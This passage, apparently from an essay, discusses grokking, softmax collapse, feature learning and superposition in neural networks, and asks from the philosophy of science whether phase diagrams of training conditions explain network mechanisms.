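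Changing the precision is the cleaner intervention because it alters little except rounding. Replacing the exponential changes the gradients throughout training, so that result doesn't show that rounding was the only obstacle to generalization. Prieto and colleagues also tried the reverse. They set the gradients for the right answers to zero, which stopped generalization in much the same way as the collapse did.

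In another experiment, they removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, which prevents the network from simply scaling up its weights. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without memorizing the training data first. Scaling up the scores may therefore contribute to the delay in generalization even when the network avoids a full collapse.

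*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports a similar effect for $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard loss, test accuracy reached 61% by about step 1,250, but a spike in the loss then cut it to 23%. With a corrected loss, accuracy rose smoothly to 85%.

The edge of a phase diagram where weight decay is zero may therefore depend on how the computer stores numbers. The same may be true of the symmetric-split experiment. Tian and colleagues used softmax with no weight decay, and Prieto and colleagues found that the collapse comes sooner with less training data. If low coverage has a similar effect, the networks might have stopped learning before they could generalize. Repeating the experiment with 64-bit arithmetic would help check this.

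Rounding in the softmax isn't the whole explanation, because shallow networks trained with squared error, which doesn't need a softmax, can grok without weight decay. However, Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* notes that weight decay can also trigger or speed up the change from lazy to rich training.

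### Controlling how much a network learns features

Kumar and colleagues tested their explanation, that a network groks by learning new features late, by controlling how much its features had to change. They replaced the network's output $f(x, \theta)$ with

$$\tilde f(x, \theta) = \alpha\,\big[f(x, \theta) - f(x, \theta_0)\big],$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting weights. When $\alpha$ is large, small changes in the weights have a large effect on the output, so the network can fit its training data while its features hardly change. When $\alpha$ is small, the weights have to move further and the features change with them. To keep the initial speed of learning the same, the researchers divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$.

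In a two-layer network that learned a quadratic function without weight decay, raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay and lowering $\alpha$ eliminated it. Lowering $\alpha$ also eliminated grokking on MNIST, with the size of the starting weights unchanged. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, grokking nearly vanished at $\alpha = 0.15$.

These results help explain why starting with larger weights can cause grokking. Multiplying all the starting weights of a two-layer network by $\sigma$ multiplies its output by about $\sigma^2$. Kumar and colleagues found that the relative movement of the weights and the final test loss depended on the product $\sigma^2\alpha$, so doubling the starting weights should have little effect on either quantity if $\alpha$ is divided by four. *Position* (2025) describes several other ways to remove the delay, including enlarging the targets and shrinking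 the inputs. In its simplified model, all of them lower the same ratio of starting weights to target.

Weight decay and $\alpha$ can also offset each other. In the transformer, generalization came after a long delay with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a weight decay of 1. Raising weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising $\alpha$ to 1.4 brought it back. The same weight decay can therefore produce prompt or late generalization, depending on $\alpha$.

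A second experiment varied how much feature learning the task required. Kumar and colleagues kept the same kind of network and random inputs but replaced the labels with patterns ranked by how easily the network could learn them with its starting features. The network learned the first-ranked pattern promptly, grokked on the 70th, and failed to generalize on the 100th.

The main weakness is that $\alpha$ is a setting that may affect more than feature learning. In networks that use a softmax, larger scores also make rounding errors more likely. The rounding objection doesn't apply to the quadratic task, which uses squared error. The transformer stopped behaving like a lazy network early in training but still grokked. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard the change from lazy to rich training as sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary.

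### Why a finer grid is not enough

A finer grid locates a boundary more precisely, but every quantity that depends on the swept condition still changes with it. For random splits, coverage is always close to $1-(1-f)^2$, so testing even a thousand values of $f$ would not separate the effect of coverage from that of the number of examples. The symmetric split separates them by changing coverage while keeping $f$ at one half.

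An intermediate quantity such as coverage makes two predictions:

- If the axis stays fixed and the intermediate quantity changes, the result should change.
- If the axis changes and the intermediate quantity stays fixed, the result should stay the same.

The first test shows that the quantity matters, and the second shows that the axis has no other important effect. Tian and colleagues' data give only rough support for both conclusions about coverage. A random 45% of the examples and half the examples with 60% of pairs kept together have similar coverage, and both lead to grokking. For softmax collapse, the evidence comes mostly from the first kind of test. The second kind would vary weight decay while keeping the right answer's lead in score fixed.

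Measuring an intermediate quantity is less informative than changing it, because the quantity may only accompany the result. In the symmetric-split networks, Tian and colleagues still found spikes in the training loss and some unusually strong Fourier frequencies, although the frequencies were less concentrated than in a network that grokked. Other researchers had linked both signs to grokking, but neither was enough to predict it here. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) adds a control with matched weight norms. Its results suggest that a fall in the entropy of the network's representations is a more immediate signal of generalization than a growing norm.

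Tomàs and colleagues could change the features directly, because a recursive feature machine stores them in a single matrix. They trained the machine on a random half of the sums modulo 29, starting from features that encoded only the fact that swapping the two numbers leaves the sum unchanged. It got a held-out pair right exactly when the training set contained the same pair in reverse order. On the symmetric split with all the doubles held out, they started from features for a different symmetry of addition, which raised accuracy on the doubles from near zero to 100% with the same training data. This is strong evidence that the split affects generalization through the features the machine learns. In neural networks, the closest equivalent so far is Pracher and colleagues' less targeted experiment with a teacher's kernel.

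## Does a phase boundary explain a mechanism?

Even when a swept condition causes what networks learn, a phase diagram may explain less than it seems to. People who ask for an explanation of a mechanism can be asking any of three questions. The table gives the answers for two boundaries, one derived and one only observed. The derived boundary separates networks that store two features in one dimension from networks that drop one of them. The observed boundary comes from Nanda and colleagues, whose networks learned modular addition within 40,000 epochs when trained on 30% of the pairs, but not when trained on 20%.

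| Question | Two equally important features in one dimension | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this network have the mechanism rather than lack it? | Each feature is active in, say, 10% of inputs and not 80% | It trained on 30% of the pairs and not 20% |
| How does the mechanism work? | The features point in opposite directions, and the ReLU removes the negative readout | The network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles |
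| Why is the boundary where it is? | The two solutions have equal losses at $p = 4/7$ | Nobody has derived it, and longer training would probably move it |

Elhage and colleagues write that their theory of superposition, with its phase diagram, explains why some neurons respond to a single feature and others to many. That answers the question in the top row only if something, such as an activation function, singles out the hidden layer's axes, a condition they also set for interpreting single neurons. The hidden layer in their model has no activation function, so its axes have no special role, and rotating all the feature directions together changes no output.

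Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions, each at 45° to the axes of a two-neuron layer, both neurons respond to both features. So the diagram shows when features share dimensions, which is only one reason a neuron might respond to several features.

### What would have happened otherwise

The case for counting a phase diagram as an explanation has two premises:

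1. To explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed under other conditions.
2. A phase diagram shows what kind of network training would have produced under other conditions.
3. Therefore, a phase diagram explains why training produced the kind of network it did.

The philosophy paper *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I* (Woodward and Hitchcock, 2003) defends the first premise against the older view that every explanation must cite a law of nature. Its companion, *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003), gives a standard form for explanations. An explanation contains the values of some variables, $X_1 = x_1, \ldots, X_n = x_n$, and a rule, $Y = g(X_1, \ldots, X_n)$, which together imply the outcome $Y = y$. The rule need not hold everywhere, but it must still hold under at least some changes made to the $X$s from outside that make a difference to $Y$.

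The superposition map fits this form. The $X$s are the probability $p$ that a feature is active and the importance $r$ of the second feature, and $Y$ is the kind of solution. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.8 at $r = 1$ changes $Y$ as required, because the network then stores one feature instead of two. Small changes in $p$ usually leave the network in the same phase, so the explanation depends on comparing settings on opposite sides of the boundary.

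Hitchcock and Woodward's own example is close to a phase diagram. Suppose that a plant's height depends on the water $X_1$ and the fertilizer $X_2$ it receives:

$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U,$$

where $U$ stands for unknown sources of error. They count this rule as explanatory, "but only minimally so". It fails if the gardener delivers the whole season's water on the last day, or uses a hose so powerful that it damages the plant. Replacing the total amount of water with the amount in each week would give a rule that survives more of these changes.

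The data fraction has the same weakness as the season's total water, because training on half of the pairs can give different results depending on whether the split keeps mirrored pairs together. Replacing the data fraction with coverage addresses this weakness in the same way as replacing the season's total water with weekly amounts.

One objection to this argument is that it would count a lookup table of settings and outcomes as an explanation, even if nobody knew why they go together. Hitchcock and Woodward reply that explanations differ in depth. Galileo's law gives the height of a fall in metres as $h = 4.9t^2$, where $t$ is the time in seconds, but it holds only near the Earth's surface. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they also work on Mars. They give a deeper explanation because they show how the fall depends on conditions that Galileo's law treats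 as fixed.

The derivation of the superposition boundary is deeper than the map in this way. The map holds for features whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the same derivation works for any positive values. Let $\mu$ be the mean of an active feature's value, $q$ its mean square, and $c$ the mean square of the smaller of two independent values. Dropping the second feature then costs $r(pq - p^2\mu^2)$, storing both as an antipodal pair costs $(1+r)p^2c$, and the two are equal at

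$$p = \frac{rq}{r\mu^2 + (1+r)c}.$$

For equally important features, the boundary is again at $p = 4/7$ when values are evenly spread, and at $p = 1/3$ when features are either 0 or 1. Elhage and colleagues mention that an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, would also have been a natural choice. With a mean of 1, it has $q = 2$ and $c = 1/2$, which puts the boundary at $p = 1$. Storing the pair would then give a lower loss than dropping a feature unless the features were always active. A phase diagram drawn only for evenly spread values doesn't show this shift in the boundary, and a finer grid wouldn't reveal it.

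The boundary between 20% and 30% of the pairs supports a much shallower explanation. It holds for one network, one weight decay, randomly chosen pairs and a limit of 40,000 epochs, and it doesn't show how the result depends on these conditions. Still, a researcher whose network failed on 20% of the pairs would learn from it that more data would have helped.

The formula also explains why the boundary is where it is, although it cites averages rather than events. Saatsi and Pexton (2013) argue that this is legitimate when explaining a regularity, and that showing how the regularity would have differed can explain it even if the explanation isn't causal. Their example is Kleiber's law, which says that an animal's metabolic rate rises roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass. The position of the superposition boundary is also a regularity, and the formula shows how it would shift if $\mu$,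 $q$ or $c$ were different.

### Reading causes from a map

Biologists have long drawn similar maps, called norms of reaction, which show how a trait varies with the environment in organisms that have the same genes. One might plot the number of facets in a fruit fly's eye against the temperature at which the fly developed. In a phase diagram, the network's design corresponds roughly to the genes and the training conditions to the environment.

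In a well-known 1974 essay, the geneticist Richard Lewontin warned against using variation among organisms to say how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. The answer depends on which genes and environments happen to be in the sample. The formula for the superposition boundary shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that two research groups each train networks at four settings:

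| Values of $p$ | Values of $r$ | Networks that store both features | What seems to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 1 | Both of those with $p = 0.1$ | Only sparsity |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.1 and 1 | Both of those with $r = 1$ | Only importance |

The groups would reach opposite conclusions about networks that follow the same rule. Both variables matter, but how much each seems to matter depends on the grid. Claims that weight decay matters more than learning rate, or data more than model size, have this problem whenever they rest on a single sweep.

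Lewontin's warning applies to summaries of a map, not to the map itself. He thought biologists should try to find the norm of reaction, because it shows what each combination of genes and environment produces. Each group's results are correct for its own settings, and a map of the whole range would show why the results disagree.

### A map without parts

On a stricter view, a phase diagram doesn't explain a mechanism at all:

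1. To explain what a system does, one must describe the parts and operations that produce it.
2. The axes of a phase diagram are training conditions and its colours are outcomes, so it describes no parts or operations.
3. Therefore, a phase diagram only describes when the mechanism appears.

In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) supports the first premise with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, one of the most successful models in neuroscience. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published it in 1952 as an equation for the action potential, the voltage spike that travels along a nerve cell. The equation adds up the currents that cross the cell's membrane, and it correctly gives the spike's shape, speed and threshold. Its sodium term contains the expression $m^3h$, in which $m$ and $h$ change with voltage and time.

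Hodgkin and Huxley nevertheless denied that their equation explained the spike. They had used two variables in the sodium term because two fitted the curves more easily than one, and they expected equations of a very different form would have predicted the data just as well. Craver argues that biologists had an explanation only when they later found the proteins that act as gated channels for sodium and potassium. He compares the original equation to Ptolemy's system of circles, which predicts where the planets will appear but doesn't explain why they move.

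Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organization in the mechanism, and its mathematical dependencies correspond to causal relations among the parts.

By this standard, the boundary in data fraction explains nothing about how a network adds. Nobody could work out from it that the network uses angles, which Nanda and colleagues learned by examining the weights and deleting frequencies. As Hodgkin and Huxley would have expected, fitting a formula to a boundary doesn't help much either, because models with and without feature learning give the grokking boundary the same general shape.

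The derived boundary explains the mechanism much better. Its derivation starts from the feature directions, $W = [1, -1]$, and follows an input through the hidden layer and the ReLU to the output. These parts and operations of the network determine the loss for the pair and explain why a linear network has no such boundary. In this case, researchers can calculate where the mechanism appears because they know how it works. The map drawn from training shows nearly the same region but doesn't describe the mechanism.

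### One equation for many neurons

Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, disputes the first premise with an example from the same field as Craver's. Class I neurons start firing very slowly and speed up smoothly as the current into them increases. Hodgkin identified them in crabs in 1948, and researchers have since found them in many other animals, including rats. Their molecular parts vary widely. There are over 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has more than a dozen kinds of channel.

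In 1986, Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that a broad family of models of these neurons all reduce to one equation,

$$\theta' = (1 - \cos\theta) + (1 + \cos\theta)\,r,$$

where $\theta$ is a position on a circle, one full turn is one spike, and $r$ here represents the input. If $r$ is negative, $\theta$ comes to rest. If $r$ is positive, substituting $x = \tan(\theta/2)$ turns the equation into $x' = x^2 + r$, and a full turn takes a time of $\pi/\sqrt{r}$. The firing rate is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{r}$, which rises continuously from zero, as in class I neurons.

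Neither $\theta$ nor $r$ stands for a part of a neuron, so the model breaks Kaplan and Craver's rule. Ross argues that it still explains why neurons with such different parts behave alike. The proof shows that the differences disappear when the models are reduced to the features that matter for firing. Adding the details of one neuron's channels would make the explanation worse, because it would no longer apply to the others.

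Kaplan and Craver reply that finding the same pattern in other systems does nothing to explain the phenomenon in the original system. This is right about a single neuron, and Ross agrees that explaining why one neuron is in class I is a different task. But it doesn't show that the shared behaviour needs no explanation of its own. *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* defends even the 1952 equation along similar lines. It argues that Hodgkin and Huxley deliberately left molecular detail out of the equation to explain the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many small events.

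The disagreement with Hitchcock and Woodward is also smaller than it looks. Craver accepts that we can use a model without parts to answer some questions about what would have happened, and he recommends mechanisms because they let us answer more. He also restricts his account to explanations of a system's behaviour by its parts, whereas a map of training conditions addresses how the system came to have those parts. The stricter argument therefore shows that a phase diagram can't explain how a mechanism works, but it doesn't show that the diagram explains nothing.

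### Causes that build and causes that set off

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. A fall in a room's temperature triggers the furnace. The electrician's wiring is a structuring cause, because it explains why a fall in temperature turns on the furnace and not the garden lights.

When a trained network receives the numbers 3 and 8 and outputs 11, the input is the triggering cause. The data fraction, weight decay and number of training steps are structuring causes, which explain why the network contains a circuit that turns 3 and 8 into 11. Changing the weight decay setting after training has no effect on the network's outputs, because the setting affects them only by changing the weights during training.

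The same distinction applies to superposition. The sparsity of the training data helps to explain why the network has two features pointing in opposite directions, but it doesn't explain why one particular reconstruction is wrong. That error occurs because both features were active in that input and partly cancelled in the hidden layer. A phase diagram charts structuring causes, so it can't replace a description of the circuit, or vice versa.

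Recent philosophical work on neural networks has mostly been about circuits. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set four conditions for the explanations this field should aim for. They must be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, make testable predictions, and trace causes through a mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), by the same researchers, defines the last condition as a continuous, step-by-step causal chain, as opposed to correlations or general laws. A phase diagram makes testable predictions, but even an accurate one isn't a mechanistic explanation under this definition, because its axes are not entities inside the network and it doesn't provide such a chain.

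Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can match a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. Neither a boundary drawn from accuracy nor algorithmic phases drawn only from predictions can test explanatory faithfulness. The derived superposition solution passes that test easily because it specifies the hidden value, $h = x_1 - x_2$, as well as the outputs.

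These conditions define good explanations in one field, and an account that fails them can still explain something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that interpretability researchers ask why a network generalizes in one specific way. The answer lies partly in the mechanism inside the network and partly in the data and training that produced that mechanism.

### Explaining by equilibrium

A calculation of the lowest loss leaves out the training process entirely, and there is an argument that it can still explain the result:

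1. One can explain some outcomes by showing that the system would have reached them from almost any starting point.
2. Comparing the losses of the possible solutions shows which one training would reach from almost any starting point.
3. Therefore, the comparison explains why a network has that solution, with no account of the steps that led to it.

The classic example of such an explanation is Ronald Fisher's answer to why most species have about as many males as females. Suppose 100 males and 200 females have 600 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males average six offspring and females three. Parents who produce more sons then have more grandchildren, and the tendency to produce sons spreads until the numbers are equal. If males outnumbered females, the tendency to produce daughters would spread instead. Elliott Sober argued in 1983 that this explanation isn't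 causal, because it would hold for almost any earlier population and doesn't describe the actual one.

Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, makes a similar argument about optimality models in general. He regards many of them as highly idealized equilibrium explanations that don't accurately represent causes. A lowest-loss boundary comes from an optimality model in which the loss is the quantity to minimize.

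Skow (2017) objects in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation* that Sober mixes up two kinds of reason. Suppose Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches the rock. Joan's catch is a reason why the window is intact, whereas Jill's throw is only a reason why the catch mattered. Skow thinks the cause of today's equal sex ratio is that the ratio was never extreme in the past, and that Fisher's argument explains why this cause has its effect.

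Skow's distinction fits the superposition boundary well. The network stores both features because they are rarely active, and the comparison of losses explains why rarity has this effect. Sober's defenders could answer that Fisher's argument is what everyone wanted to know, and Skow agrees that it is a good response to the question. What we call these two pieces of information matters little to someone studying networks, who needs both.

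The second premise is a bigger problem because it is false for many networks. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, no run went from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon had the lower loss. The premise seems roughly true in the two-feature model, since the map from training closely resembles the calculated one. Equilibrium can't explain the boundary between 20% and 30% of the pairs, because the networks were probably still moving toward a different solution when training stopped.

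### Showing that details do not matter

In 2014, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice extended this idea to models that look nothing like the systems they represent but still behave like them. In one such model, imaginary particles hop around a grid of hexagons. The average motion of many particles reproduces the flow of a real fluid through a pipe, which is fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls.

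Batterman and Rice say that the grid model explains fluid flow because physicists can show why the details it leaves out are irrelevant. Physicists can repeatedly average out the small-scale structure of a system. If this procedure takes the grid model and many real fluids to the same end point, the differences between them can't affect the flow. The flow depends on the features that remain, such as the conservation of momentum.

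Marc Lange raised three objections in 2015:

- If the model explains the fluid because both reach the same end point, the fluid should equally explain the model, which no scientist believes.
- Reaching the same end point is itself a shared feature, so the account isn't really an alternative to explaining by shared features.
- An explanation that cites a symmetry of the fluid is not incomplete just because it doesn't explain why the fluid has that symmetry.

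*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that Lange has mistaken what they want to explain. They want to explain the pattern that many different systems share, and neither the model nor any one fluid explains the other. The model is informative about a particular fluid only after someone has shown that the differences between the two don't matter. The paper grants that reaching the same end point may count as a shared feature, but replies that this doesn't specify how accurate a model has to be.

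The reply to the first objection seems right, but it makes the approach more demanding. A toy model of superposition explains something about language models only if someone shows that the differences between the toy model and language models are irrelevant. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Some details clearly matter even within the toy model, where the boundary for equally important features is at 1/3, 4/7 or 1, depending on how the features' values are distributed.

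The approach works better for the timing of grokking. Models with fixed features and networks that learn new ones have similar boundaries because learning rate and weight decay set the same timescale in both. This explanation doesn't depend on how each of them generalizes, so we can learn little about that from the boundary.

Researchers have not shown that many details are irrelevant to the data-fraction boundary. Some studies have made a start by varying the prime while keeping the network fixed, but their results conflict on whether the critical fraction changes.

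### Explaining networks by how they are trained

Some researchers think that training conditions explain a network better than its circuits do. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. The trained network has millions of weights, and they know of nobody who can say how it tells a cat from a dog. They suggest that people currently understand such networks best through the architecture, loss function and learning rule.

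They argue that a trained network can't be compressed into a short description without leaving out facts it needs to work. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without ever losing, but no known short list of rules is enough for Go. Researchers can't readily compress networks that classify photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still far too many for a person to follow. Most of the information in these networks comes from the world. For example, nobody could work out from a principle that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them.

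Lillicrap and Kording draw the same conclusion for the brain. They recommend asking how it "learns to work" instead of how it works. In a related proposal, Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2019 that neuroscientists should study the brain's objectives, learning rules and architectures. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System (2020)* explains that such proposals rest on the idea that specific computations simply emerge from these three factors. It also notes two difficulties. The recipe for a network includes its training data, which can't be made compact, and simpler descriptions of trained networks may exist that would add to our understanding.

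Phase diagrams show another limit of explaining a network by its training recipe. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on 20% and 30% of the pairs had the same architecture, loss function and learning rule, but only one group generalized in time. Even someone who knew the recipe perfectly would have needed to run it or have a theory of it to find that out. A phase diagram supplies this missing part of the explanation by connecting the recipe to what it produces.

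For the two-feature model, theory gives a formula for the boundary that depends only on the data, the architecture and the loss function. The learning rule affects only whether training reaches the better solution. For modular addition, however, the learning rule and the number of training steps help determine where the observed boundary lies.

The argument from compression is also weakest for the networks with the best phase diagrams. Lillicrap and Kording imagine a language in which people could write a working network without training it. A person could come close to this for modular addition by writing down the Fourier circuit's four steps and choosing a few frequencies. Their argument is more convincing for large language models, which have absorbed far more facts about the world. Phase diagrams would be most useful for these models, but training enough copies at different settings to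 make a detailed one is too expensive.

Naomi Saphra gives a different reason for studying training in the essay "Interpretability Creationism" (2023). Biologists explain many features of organisms by their evolutionary history, and some of those features no longer have a use. Saphra argues that researchers who examine only a finished network can mistakenly assign a purpose to everything in it.

For example, partway through training on modular addition, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied contained both a Fourier circuit and a memorized solution. Further training removed the memorized solution, but someone who saw the network only at that earlier point might conclude that it needed both. Superposition can also be left over from earlier training, as it was in the networks that had a dimension for every feature but stopped sharing dimensions only after longer training. One would have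 to track the same networks over time to see that the sharing was temporary.
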